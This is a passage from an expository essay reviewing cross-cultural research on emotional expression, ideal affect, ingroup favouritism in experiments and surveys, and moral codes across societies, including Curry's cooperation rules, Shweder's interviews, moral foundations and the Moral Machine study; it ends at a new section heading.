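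Defenders of universality have better evidence from people born blind, who cannot have copied expressions by sight. The psychologist Jessica Tracy told Suttie (2017) that such people can produce a recognisable display of pride, and that she had also found evidence for the display in a remote part of Burkina Faso. The Paul Ekman Group points out that Darwin claimed universality only for a specific set of expressions. So far, the evidence for shared expressions is strongest for smiles and laughter, and much weaker for the idea that people everywhere recognise a separate face for each unpleasant emotion.

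### What people want to feel

Recognising a feeling is different from wanting it. The psychologist Jeanne Tsai calls the feelings people want to have "ideal affect" and the feelings they do have "actual affect". *Dynamics of ideal affect* (Tsai, 2013) reports that across several cultures, most people want to feel more positive than negative, and better than they actually feel.

People from different cultures differ in which pleasant feelings they want. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) describe earlier surveys in which European Americans valued excitement and enthusiasm more than Hong Kong Chinese did, and calm less. Chinese Americans valued excitement more than the Hong Kong Chinese did, and calm more than the European Americans did. Because Chinese Americans know both cultures, these results suggest that people learn part of the preference. One person might therefore prefer a crowded concert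 and another a quiet walk, though both want to enjoy themselves.

*A meta-analytic review of cultural variation in affect valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that cultures differ more in how people want to feel than in how they do feel. European Americans still valued excitement more than East Asians did, but they valued calm more than they used to. East Asian groups also differed from one another, as did people of different ages, sexes and social classes within a culture.

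The contrast is therefore more complicated than a West that values excitement and an East that values calm. *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk* describes Latin Americans as valuing excitement over calm because lively feelings help them get along. But the Stanford Culture and Emotion Lab, which Tsai directs, still lists as an open question what people in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa want to feel.

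People may also disagree about how important it is to feel good. PsyPost's *Happiness maximization appears to be a culturally specific preference* describes a study in which people from countries culturally distant from the United States were less interested in being as happy as possible. They may have given more weight to family duty or social harmony. The preference for pleasant feelings over unpleasant ones seems to be very widely shared, but people differ in how highly they rank pleasure among other goods and in the kind of pleasure they hope for.

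### Joy and grief without a common face

People can share a core of values without reading each other's faces correctly. If a Trobriand father and a Spanish father each lost a son, each might misjudge the other's emotion from a photograph, but both would have lost someone they loved. People's values show in which events make them glad or sad, so grief at a death is evidence that the dead person mattered to the mourner, whatever the mourner's face looks like.

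Ekman's work with the Fore is useful evidence even if Russell's criticism of its method is right. When villagers showed how they would look if their child had died, Americans saw sadness, so both groups apparently understood what such a death means to a parent. Constructionists such as Gendron and colleagues can accept this, because they expect people to agree about emotions where their lives contain similar situations, and parents everywhere can lose a child.

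Unfamiliar emotions can also reveal shared values. Majid describes *awumbuk*, a listlessness that the Baining of Papua New Guinea feel for about three days after overnight guests leave. English has no word for it, but English speakers may recognise something of it from the quiet of a house after old friends have left. It may reflect how much the Baining value company, though it could also be partly exhaustion, since one description calls it a "social hangover".

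This evidence mostly concerns whether the same emotions are present across cultures. Researchers chose the death of a child and the arrival of friends because the expected feelings seemed obvious, and they have done much less to find out which other events please or sadden people everywhere. Visible reactions are an unreliable guide to what people feel, since the Brazilian mothers held back their tears for dead infants. People who recognise the same grief may also respond to it differently. *How Culture Shapes the Way We Care for Other People's Emotions* (Steigman, 2026) describes a study of 17 countries in which people in more individualistic cultures were more motivated to make others feel better.

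A shared value can also divide people, as ethnocentrism does. Fans at a football match may all value winning, but a late goal delights one team's fans and dismays the other's.

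## Favouring one's own group in experiments and surveys

People favour their own group even when they joined it only a few minutes ago. Psychologists once thought this bias came mainly from conflict between groups. In 1954 Muzafer Sherif split boys at an American summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes, and the groups were soon raiding each other's cabins. Tajfel and Turner (1979) agreed that open conflict is often enough to set groups against each other, but argued that it isn't necessary.

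### The minimal-group experiment

Their evidence included a 1971 experiment by Henri Tajfel and his colleagues. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes the experiment. Tajfel's team asked boys aged 14 and 15 to guess the number of dots on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each boy privately which group he belonged to, supposedly based on his answers but really at random. The boys did not know who else was in their group. Each boy then divided rewards between other boys, but could not give any to himself.

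The boys had to pick from fixed pairs of amounts. A simplified choice might look like this:

| Option | Boy in own group | Boy in other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| B | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| C | 19 | 25 | 44 |

Option C gives the most to the boy's own group and the most overall, while B is the fairest. A boy would choose A only if he cared more about beating the other group than about how much anyone received. The boys Tajfel studied consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total.

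Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that people favour their own group more when they think they chose it or share its fate, and less when researchers emphasise equality. Most participants in these experiments have been white, middle-class students from rich countries. In a 2014 comparison, Americans favoured their own group more than Japanese participants did.

### Three games

Economists study generosity with simple games played for money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the split. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. A purely selfish second player would accept any offer above zero, so a purely selfish first player would offer as little as possible.

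In the prisoner's dilemma, both players decide at the same time whether to help each other. In one version, each starts with 10 units and may give any number of them to the other, and the experimenter doubles whatever they give. A player therefore ends up with

payoff = 10 − units given + 2 × units the partner gave

If both players either keep everything or give everything, the payoffs are:

| | Second player keeps 10 | Second player gives 10 |
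|---|---|---|
| **First player keeps 10** | 10 each | first 30, second 0 |
| **First player gives 10** | first 0, second 30 | 20 each |

A player loses one unit for every unit they give, whatever the partner does, so a selfish player keeps everything. Two selfish players therefore end up with only 10 units each, when they could have had 20 each. The amount a player gives shows how much they are willing to give up to benefit the partner, though it may also depend on whether they expect the partner to give too.

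### Compatriots and foreigners in 42 nations

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people play this version online. Each person made 12 decisions, each with a different partner, who was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unstated nationality. Most participants played for imaginary money, but some in Brazil, India and Poland played for real money and showed the same bias.

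On average, people gave away 41% of their units. In all 42 nations, they gave more to compatriots than to the other partners, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The difference averaged 0.22 standard deviations, which is small. If gifts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot would be larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else about 56% of the time.

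The bias ranged from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, but individuals differed far more than nations did. The standard deviation was 1.25 within nations and 0.13 between them, so differences between nations accounted for about 1% of the variance, though random choices may have lowered that figure. Nations with very different cultures were about equally biased.

One theory is that people favour their own group to protect their reputation in it. Romano and colleagues tested this by telling participants that some of their choices would appear online under a pseudonym. People gave more to everyone in those rounds, and the bias hardly changed. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and those who expected this tended to be more biased.

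The participants all came from online panels, which may make nations look more alike than they are, as in the surveys of love. Romano and colleagues note that earlier experiments in less industrialised societies found larger differences in favouritism.

Bias towards people of one's own nationality might depend on a shared flag, history or language. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, used groups that had no history. They assigned 1,850 people to teams according to their answers in a colour task, then had them compete against someone from the other team for a bonus. In a version of the dictator game, each person repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving up a little to help another player considerably. The odds of helping were 4.57 times as high when the other player was on the same team. At that ratio, someone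 who helped members of the other team one time in five would help teammates slightly more than half the time. The bias appeared in every country, but its size varied substantially.

A group label doesn't always lead people to favour their own group. In *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, people in a mentoring programme played the prisoner's dilemma with someone from their own centre and someone from another. Most (68%) treated both partners alike, and the rest were evenly split between favouring their own centre and favouring the other. This result fits the fact that people belong to many groups at once and don't care about all of them.

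### Ultimatum offers in 15 small-scale societies

In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) asked whether the generosity of university students reflected human nature or merely student culture. Their team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies. Purely selfish behaviour was not the norm in any of them, but behaviour varied much more between these societies than it had between groups of students.

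Students usually offer a little under half. Average offers in the 15 societies ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Aché, who share most of their meat, offered 51% on average. The Machiguenga accepted nearly every low offer, while the Au and Gnau of New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half, probably because a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

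*In Search of Homo Economicus*, an earlier report on the same project, found that two features predicted much of the variation in offers between societies. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and where they gained more from working with people outside the family. A Lamalera whaling boat needs a large crew, for example, while Machiguenga families do most of their work alone. An individual's wealth or trading experience did not predict offers, so people seem to have followed local custom more than personal habit. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the project covered only 15 societies and the fieldworkers themselves ranked them on both features.

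Players' partners were anonymous members of their own community, so the offers show how people treat an unnamed neighbour, not how much they prefer neighbours to outsiders. Fellow villagers are evidently entitled to much more in some societies than in others.

### Dividing money between someone close and a stranger

The most representative evidence on partiality comes from *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025), a survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from their country, and the other was a relative, friend, neighbour, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background. Another question asked them to divide the money between a stranger from their own country and a stranger from anywhere in the world.

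Since people could not keep any of the money, their answers don't depend on how generous they are overall. In a simple model of the choice,

share for the closer person = *c* / (*c* + *s*)

where *c* and *s* are the weights someone gives to the interests of the closer person and the stranger. Someone who cares twice as much about a friend would give the friend two-thirds, or $667. Cappelen and colleagues call a person who always splits the money equally a universalist.

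On average, people gave about 63% to the closer person. About 27% always split the money equally, and 6% always gave everything to the closer person. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. Despite this range, differences between countries accounted for only 8.4% of the variance among individuals. That figure is probably an underestimate, because some respondents seemed confused about who was receiving the money.

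Countries largely agreed on whom to favour most. Family came first in 55 of the 60 countries, and friends came second in 42. This is unusually good evidence that countries share an order of preference as well as the preferences themselves, though the order covers groups of people and not the other things people value.

Many people also seem to think this favouritism is right. Half of the respondents were asked what they considered morally right, and this wording reduced the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points. Some people therefore see partiality as a duty, which fits the view of psychologists who count loyalty among the foundations of morality.

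### Who counts as one's own

In all 60 countries, the average respondent favoured the closer person. Together with the experiments and the inclusion of ethnocentrism on Brown's list, this makes it plausible that people in every society tend to favour their own. Many people split the money equally, so the tendency is not shared by every individual.

Who counts as "one's own" is much less fixed. Edward Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer of southern Sudan in the 1930s, described villages that fought each other but joined forces when a more distant section of the tribe threatened them both. Most of the nations in Romano's experiment are recent, and many participants' ancestors would not have seen a compatriot as one of their own. The boundary can also be gradual. idw's *People like to share* (2026) describes an experiment in 25 nations in which people were more generous to foreigners whose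 nation seemed similar to theirs.

In psychology, a person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person takes into account. Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023), in *Moral expansiveness around the world*, measured its size among 6,665 people, mostly students, in 36 countries. Participants placed each of 30 entities, including relatives, villains, animals and plants, in one of three rings of moral concern or outside them all. An entity in the innermost ring scored 3 and one outside the rings scored 0, so totals could range from 0 to 90. The average total was 46, and only about 4% of the variance was between countries. Because most participants were students, the study probably understates the differences between countries.

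The total also doesn't show who or what is inside the circle. Suppose one person puts family, countrymen, admired people, stigmatised people and foreigners in the innermost ring and leaves out everything else, while another does the same with family, animals, plants and the environment. Both would score 45, close to the world average, but they would disagree about whether to clear a forest to house refugees.

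People can also endorse the same universal principle but apply it to different people. In *Universalism values and the inclusiveness of our moral universe* (2007), the psychologist Shalom Schwartz used national samples from 21 countries to compare people's support for universalism, which includes values such as equality and social justice, with their views on immigrants and their activities for the wider society. In societies with high moral inclusiveness, people took these values to apply to all members of the society. Elsewhere, people who agreed that everyone deserves equal treatment may have meant a smaller group by "everyone". Similar average support for equality in two countries is therefore weak evidence that their people want the same individuals treated equally.

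### Explanations for narrower and wider circles

Researchers have proposed that how broadly people care about others depends on how their society organises families, work, religion and government. Cappelen and colleagues tested several of these ideas by correlating features of countries with their average universalism.

| Feature of the country | Correlation with universalism | After adjusting for income |
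|---|---|---|
| Tight kinship among ancestors | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Cousin marriage today | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Irrigation by ancestors | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The argument about kinship is that people who farm and trade mainly with relatives benefit from strong duties to relatives and have less need of strangers. Irrigation may similarly tie farmers to their neighbours, because they have to build and maintain the channels together. The correlations fit both arguments, although Galton's problem weakens the evidence. Romano and colleagues found no link between kinship and favouring compatriots. Perhaps tight kinship mainly affects how people weigh relatives against everyone else, which the prisoner's dilemma with foreigners did not test.

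Markets might widen people's concern by giving them reasons to deal fairly with strangers. Offers in the ultimatum game support this, but there is little sign in the survey that wealth has the same effect. People in richer countries were slightly less universalist (a correlation of −0.24), contrary to the common belief that the rich West is unusually impartial. Education doesn't have a consistent effect either. In rich Western countries, graduates were more universalist than other people, but in low- and middle-income countries they were less universalist.

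Religion seems able both to extend people's concern to strangers and to limit it to fellow believers. Some researchers credit the medieval Western church with weakening clans by banning marriage between cousins, which could explain the correlation with Christianity. Benjamin Purzycki and his colleagues found in 2016 that people in eight communities gave more to distant strangers of their own religion if they believed in a god who knows and punishes what people do. In the global survey, religious people gave slightly less to the more distant person than non-religious people did, and Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found more bias towards teammates in countries where religion was more important.

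The evidence that threat increases this bias is mixed. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found more bias in countries with less effective governments and more deaths from COVID-19, as they had predicted. They also count their result for past disease as support, although the bias was larger where the disease burden had been lower. Romano and colleagues found no link between disease and favouring compatriots, and in Kirkland's study a country's homicide rate did not predict the size of its people's moral circles. War may have a stronger effect. In 2014 Michal Bauer and his colleagues reported that people in Georgia and Sierra Leone who had experienced war between the ages of 7 and 20 were more committed to sharing equally, but only with their own group.

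Trust predicts the size of people's moral circles better than homicide does. Within countries, people who trusted others had larger moral circles, and those who saw a wide gap between rich and poor had smaller ones. These links don't show which came first, since people who care about strangers may also be more willing to trust them.

Cappelen and colleagues also compared age groups within each country and found that people who had spent more of their lives under democracy were more universalist. Migrants from more democratic countries were also more universalist than other migrants living in the same place. However, the team had reversed the answers of about 7% of respondents, who seemed to have mixed up the two recipients. Without that correction, the results on experience of democracy were not statistically significant.

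### Partiality without hostility

People who favour their own group need not wish others harm. The psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that much discrimination comes from helping insiders more, not from wanting to hurt outsiders. Romano and colleagues' results fit this, since the bias came from a wish to favour compatriots, not to harm foreigners. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found that the most generous participants generally showed the most bias, so spite is unlikely to have been their main motive.

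The prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of hostility because it gives players no way to harm anyone. In 2008 Nir Halevy and his colleagues let players pay either to help their own group or, for the same amount, to help it and also take money from the other group. Most of those who paid chose only to help their own group. The boys in Tajfel's experiments behaved less benignly when they reduced the two groups' combined payout to keep their own group ahead.

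Favouritism can also hurt people without any ill will when there is not enough for everyone. An official who gives the only vacant post to his cousin deprives every other applicant of it, whereas a parent who reads to her own children takes nothing from the neighbours' children. Scarcity can also cause conflict between members of the same group. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) let people in 51 nations spend money to take a partner's resources or protect their own. People spent more when paired with a member of their own group than with an outsider, and this effect emerged when they thought resources within their group were scarce.

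## Moral codes in ethnographies, interviews and questionnaires

Many people seem to regard favouring a relative or friend as a duty. To find out what else moral codes contain, researchers have searched ethnographies, interviewed people about particular acts and asked them to rate general statements.

### Seven rules in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for societies that consider cooperation wrong. They chose seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods, and respecting property. They then searched the eHRAF archive for passages on ethics and norms in 60 societies, a sample designed to reduce Galton's problem. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers read them all, and a third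 coder, who did not know the hypothesis, read those that seemed relevant. The coders recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad.

The behaviour was considered good in 961 of the 962 such observations the coders made. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired a person for stealing openly because it showed that the thief feared no one. Seven other passages showed that the Chuuk also approved of respecting property.

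No behaviour appeared in every society. Respect for property appeared in 90% of them, help for relatives in 78% and the division of disputed goods in only 15%. The last figure is low partly because the coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a conflict. Ethnographers often reported praise for ordinary sharing, but didn't always say whether people shared with relatives, friends or strangers. Societies with more text in the archive also showed more of the seven rules (a correlation of 0.43), so many of the missing rules probably existed but weren't recorded. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religion in 15 cultures, warns that missing data of this kind can bias research on coded ethnographies.

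The figure of 961 out of 962 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coding rules made approval easy to find. A bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as a sign that people thought the behaviour good, and English has few stock phrases that express disapproval of such behaviour. Still, if a society despised people for helping a brother, an ethnographer would surely have thought that worth describing, and the search found no such society.

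Evidence that a society praises a rule doesn't show how much weight it gives that rule relative to others. Seven rules can be ranked by importance in 5,040 ways, and a society with any of these rankings could have produced the same result. In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from China. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father when the two conflict. Both valued family and disapproved of theft, but they would have given the son opposite advice.

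Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each rule. They found 18 other passages in which the rules conflicted, half of them about a choice between family and group. They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently. In some, the duty to take revenge seemed overwhelming, while in others keeping the peace within the group seemed to matter more.

### A machine reading of 256 societies

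Reading by hand is slow, so for *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) used a computer to search the archive's paragraphs on ethics for 256 societies, including the original 60. They listed words related to each of the seven rules, such as "clan" for family and "birthright" for property, and the computer counted how many words in each paragraph were on the lists. A statistical model fitted to the earlier hand-coding then used the counts to predict which rules were present.

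| Rule | By hand, 60 societies | By machine, same 60 | By machine, 196 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help relatives | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Be brave (by machine, brave or generous) | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Divide disputed goods | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

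The machine usually flagged too many paragraphs. For the family rule, it flagged 579 in the original sample, but human coders had found the rule in only 110 of those. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is probably about the same in the other 196 societies, so the true figures there should resemble the hand-coded ones. This is plausible because moral words appeared at similar rates in the two sets of paragraphs.

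A more serious limitation is that counting words can't distinguish approval from disapproval. A paragraph that says helping one's family is good gets the same score as one that says it is bad. The machine reading therefore shows that people in most societies talk about the seven behaviours, but not that they approve of them.

Some of the paragraphs are hard to reconcile with a universal rule. An ethnographer reported that the !Kung place no value on fighting and admire healers rather than fighters. The earlier study had treated bravery as one of several ways to earn respect, so this case may count more against the bravery rule than against the wider theory. Among Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of". Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal because a successful theft showed self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as one rule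 overriding another, with courage outranking property. If so, these peoples have the same rules as people who abhor theft but rank them very differently.

### Whether morality is cooperation

The seven rules come from Curry's theory of "morality as cooperation", according to which morals are solutions to recurring problems of living together. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a rule that people should return favours and punish cheats makes helping worthwhile. When two people want the same piece of land, they can avoid a fight if the weaker one defers or if both respect whoever arrived first. The theory predicts that people will regard each solution as good, and that societies will rank the solutions according to the problems they face most often.

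Critics replied in the same journal that morality covers much more than cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom pointed out that people care how others treat corpses, and that someone outraged by a man having sex with a pig is not objecting to a lack of cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the example of the Hindu ban on killing cows, which they think has caused hunger and has nothing to do with how people treat one another. Wong added that people admire ideals of a worthwhile life, and that a Confucian, for example, may value a ritual partly because someone performs it gracefully.

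Curry and colleagues replied that many of these rules may turn out to concern cooperation. They proposed that Hindus may protect cows because they see the animals as family or as a symbol of their group, and that bans on adultery protect an agreement between spouses. They accepted Wong's point that a fulfilling life includes goods such as beauty, but classed these as values outside morality.

These answers weaken the theory as much as they defend it. If a food taboo counts as cooperation with relatives because people regard the cow as a mother, it is hard to think of a rule that the theory couldn't explain, which is Geertz's dilemma again. The theory is stronger when it makes a definite prediction, such as that no society will condemn people for returning favours. The ethnographic search was a fair test of that prediction, whatever else morality includes.

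### Interviews in Bhubaneswar

Ethnographers choose what to record, but interviewers can ask everyone about the same cases. In the 1980s the anthropologist Richard Shweder, with Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller, interviewed people in Bhubaneswar, a temple town in eastern India, and in Hyde Park, Chicago. They asked whether each of 39 acts was wrong, how serious it was, and whether people could make it acceptable by changing the custom.

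In one case, a man's eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Brahmin children ranked this as the most serious offence of the 39, whereas Americans saw nothing wrong with it. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), Brahmins thought that a son who did either in the ten days after the death violated the purity that mourning requires. In another case, a husband beats his wife black and blue because she went to the cinema without his permission. The Americans condemned him, but many of the Brahmins thought he was right to do it. The two groups agreed about several cases. For example, both thought it was wrong to break a promise to a child or kick a sleeping dog.

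Shweder and his colleagues later sorted the reasons people in Bhubaneswar gave into three "ethics", known as the Big Three:

- *Autonomy* concerns harm, rights and fairness to individuals.
- *Community* concerns duty, hierarchy and loyalty to a family or group.
- *Divinity* concerns sanctity, purity and the natural or sacred order.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues disputed how deep the disagreement went. The Brahmins believed that a son who broke the mourning rules endangered his father's soul, and an American who believed the same might also condemn the haircut. On this reading, both groups share a rule against harming one's father and disagree about what happens after death. Moody-Adams raised a similar doubt about the Hopi children's games with birds. The objection works better for the haircut than for the beaten wife, because both groups knew that the beating hurt her.

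One way to answer Turiel was to find acts that people condemn even though they think nobody is harmed. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias told stories about such acts to 360 adults and children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities. In one story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Most American college students found this disgusting but permissible. Many poorer participants, especially in Brazil, said it was wrong even though it hurt no one. Answers generally differed more between social classes than between cities, so the ethic of divinity does not separate India from the West as neatly as the original interviews suggested.

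In 1999 Paul Rozin and his colleagues tested whether people link each ethic to a particular emotion. American and Japanese students tended to match violations of community with contempt, of autonomy with anger, and of divinity with disgust. But they had to choose among those three emotions, so Russell's objection to forced choice applies here too. The Big Three are probably best seen as a useful way to sort the reasons people give. They don't show that everyone has three separate moral faculties, and the original list came from a single town.

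### Six moral foundations

*Separate and unequal*, a 2026 paper on moral judgments of other people, describes moral foundations theory as an expansion of Shweder's scheme. Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004. They suggested that people everywhere are prepared to develop certain moral intuitions, but that each culture builds a different code on them. The five foundations in the first version were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

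The questionnaire for measuring moral foundations worked poorly outside the West. Answers to questions about the same foundation were often only weakly correlated, and the questionnaire failed tests of measurement invariance across 27 countries and between Iran and the United States. One question about purity asked whether an act would please God, so it partly measured religious belief.

Atari and colleagues therefore wrote a new questionnaire. They tried out statements in India, the United States, Iran, Ecuador and China, then tested the resulting questionnaire on 3,902 people in 19 other nations, about 205 in each. They also split fairness into equality, such as wanting everybody to have the same income, and proportionality, such as wanting harder workers to earn more. The two were only weakly correlated (0.21 on average), so many people endorse both and many endorse neither.

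People rated how well each of 36 statements described them, from 1 to 5.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Between-country share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Sparing others pain | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 14% |
| Equality | Equal treatment and outcomes | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 10% |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 14% |
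| Loyalty | Siding with one's group | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 18% |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and tradition | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17% |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 30% |

The ICCs in the last column were calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Purity differed most between nations, followed by loyalty. But even for purity, about 70% of the variance was among people in the same nation.

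The purity scores are also the least comparable. Comparing averages requires each question's baseline, *a*, to be equal across groups, and Atari and colleagues used a method that tolerates unequal baselines in up to 25% of cases. The share was 5.3% for care, 24.6% for loyalty, just within the limit, and 39.5% for purity, well over it. The statement that the body is like a temple worked least consistently. These results are respectable by the standards of the field, since Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, found that almost no personality questionnaire supports comparisons of average scores.

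The difference in purity is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45, the order one would expect if the questions measured something like Shweder's divinity. Japan's scores are more doubtful. Japanese respondents had the lowest average on every foundation except purity, which could mean that they avoid emphatic answers rather than that they care less about morality in general.

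The national averages also show roughly how each nation ranks the six foundations. Care came first or second in 17 of the 19 nations, and either equality or purity came last in all of them. Part of this shared order reflects the wording, because some statements are much easier to accept than others. Hardly anyone denies that caring for people who have suffered is a virtue, while many egalitarians would hesitate to agree that the world would be better if everyone earned the same. Differences in the order between nations are more informative, because participants everywhere answered the same statements. Purity came last in eight nations, including Ireland and France, and equality came last in the other 11.

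People within a country also differ. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* reports that people on the left prioritize care and especially equality, while conservatives consider all six foundations important. In the United States, answers fall into two groups, with care and equality in one and the other foundations in the second. Atari and colleagues found only one group in 16 of their 19 nations. An American who hears that a stranger is very patriotic may guess that the stranger cares less about equality, but that guess would have little basis in most countries.

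The samples matched each nation's age and sex profile fairly well, but all the participants were online. In *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024), Atari cautions that the participants had enough education to complete an online survey. The results are weak evidence about people like the !Kung or the Hadza.

### Two lists of moral concerns

Curry's seven rules and Haidt's foundations overlap on loyalty, respect for authority and some form of fairness. Curry and colleagues object that moral foundations theory omits duties to relatives, returning favours, bravery and property, and that Haidt and colleagues added foundations without a principle for deciding what belongs. They think care is too general to be a single foundation, because looking after one's child and helping a trading partner solve different problems. They also predict that purity is not a separate part of morality,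 because they think people moralise disgust only when it serves cooperation, for example by leading people to dispose of corpses safely.

Atari and colleagues reply that the cooperation theory leaves out purity, a concern especially important outside the West. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, makes a similar criticism. Supporters of moral foundations theory have never claimed that their own list is complete. They have written that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or only five, and they count honour and ownership among the candidates.

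The evidence can't settle which list is right, because each team mostly found what it had looked for. Curry's coders did not record purity, and Atari's questionnaire had no scale for property or for duties to relatives. Either team might well have found that other concerns were widespread if it had included them. The studies do show that several concerns on each list are common across very different societies, even if neither theory is correct.

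### Accidents and intentions

People who share a rule may still disagree about who has broken it. Western courts treat murder and a fatal accident very differently, and many psychologists assumed that people everywhere judge wrongdoers mainly by their intentions. The anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues tested this in 2016 with 322 people in ten communities, eight of them small-scale societies. Participants heard stories about acts such as taking another person's bag or poisoning a water supply, done on purpose or by accident, and judged how bad each act was.

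Intentions made some difference to moral judgements in every community, but the effect was large in Los Angeles and very small on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Hadza and Himba participants judged poisoning the water about equally bad whether or not it was intentional, perhaps because it would endanger everyone. Most communities accepted self-defence and necessity as at least a partial excuse for hitting someone.

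Yasawans can consider intentions, but their customs discourage speculation about what other people are thinking. In 2019 Rita McNamara and her colleagues found that Yasawans usually judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. When the researchers got them to concentrate on thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. Judging by intention would fall short of an accessibility universal on Norenzayan and Heine's scale, because it comes much more readily in some places than in others. If a man accidentally kills a neighbour, he and the neighbour's family may agree that killing is wrong but disagree about whether he deserves punishment.

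### The Moral Machine

Edmond Awad and his colleagues (2018) collected a much larger set of judgments with the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do if its brakes failed. In each case the car had to kill one of two groups, which might differ in number, age, sex, fitness, social status, species or whether they were crossing legally. They gathered almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

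Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and his colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three broad clusters:

- The *Western* cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- The *Eastern* cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for saving the young was much weaker.
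- The *Southern* cluster consists mainly of Latin American countries, along with France and some places with French influence. It had a stronger preference for saving the young and people of high status, and a weaker one for saving humans over pets.

The clusters describe averages, so they don't imply that any two people from different clusters would disagree. The visitors were also volunteers, many of them young men with a university education. Most importantly, the website forced them to choose. In 2020, when Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people treat everyone equally, most ignored features such as age and sex. The Moral Machine may therefore have recorded preferences that many people would rather not act on.

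Awad and his colleagues found a clearer example of a shared ranking in a 2020 study of 70,000 people in 42 countries. Each person judged three versions of a dilemma in which killing one man would save five. In every country, people were most willing to accept diverting a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill him, and least willing to accept pushing him in front of it. The share of people who accepted each act varied considerably between countries.

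### Shared concerns, different order and reach

Ethnographies, interviews and questionnaires all record duties to help other people, loyalty to a group, respect for elders or leaders, and some idea of fairness. Judging by the interviews and questionnaires, purity may also belong on this list, though many people in the West give it little weight. The seven rules, the three ethics and the six foundations are different ways of classifying mostly the same values.

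Evidence on whether cultures rank moral concerns alike is mixed, partly because researchers have asked people to rank different things. In the supplement to their study, Curry and colleagues cite a 1976 survey in which people in six countries, including India, Iran and the United States, broadly agreed on which offences were more serious than others. People also agree about the trolley problem. These questions mostly concern plain harms to other people. Agreement is weaker when helping a relative conflicts with a duty to the wider community, and weaker still when an act violates purity but injures nobody, which is how Americans saw the haircut.

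Societies also differ in whom the rules protect. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people tended to judge a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local leader approved of it. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa objected in 2016 that most participants had still called the acts wrong. The ethnographic count hardly tests this kind of limit, because the codebook's entry on theft recorded only whether people condemned stealing "from your group at least". A Bedouin who would never rob his neighbour but was proud of taking an enemy's cattle could therefore count as respecting property.

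## Value priorities in world surveys

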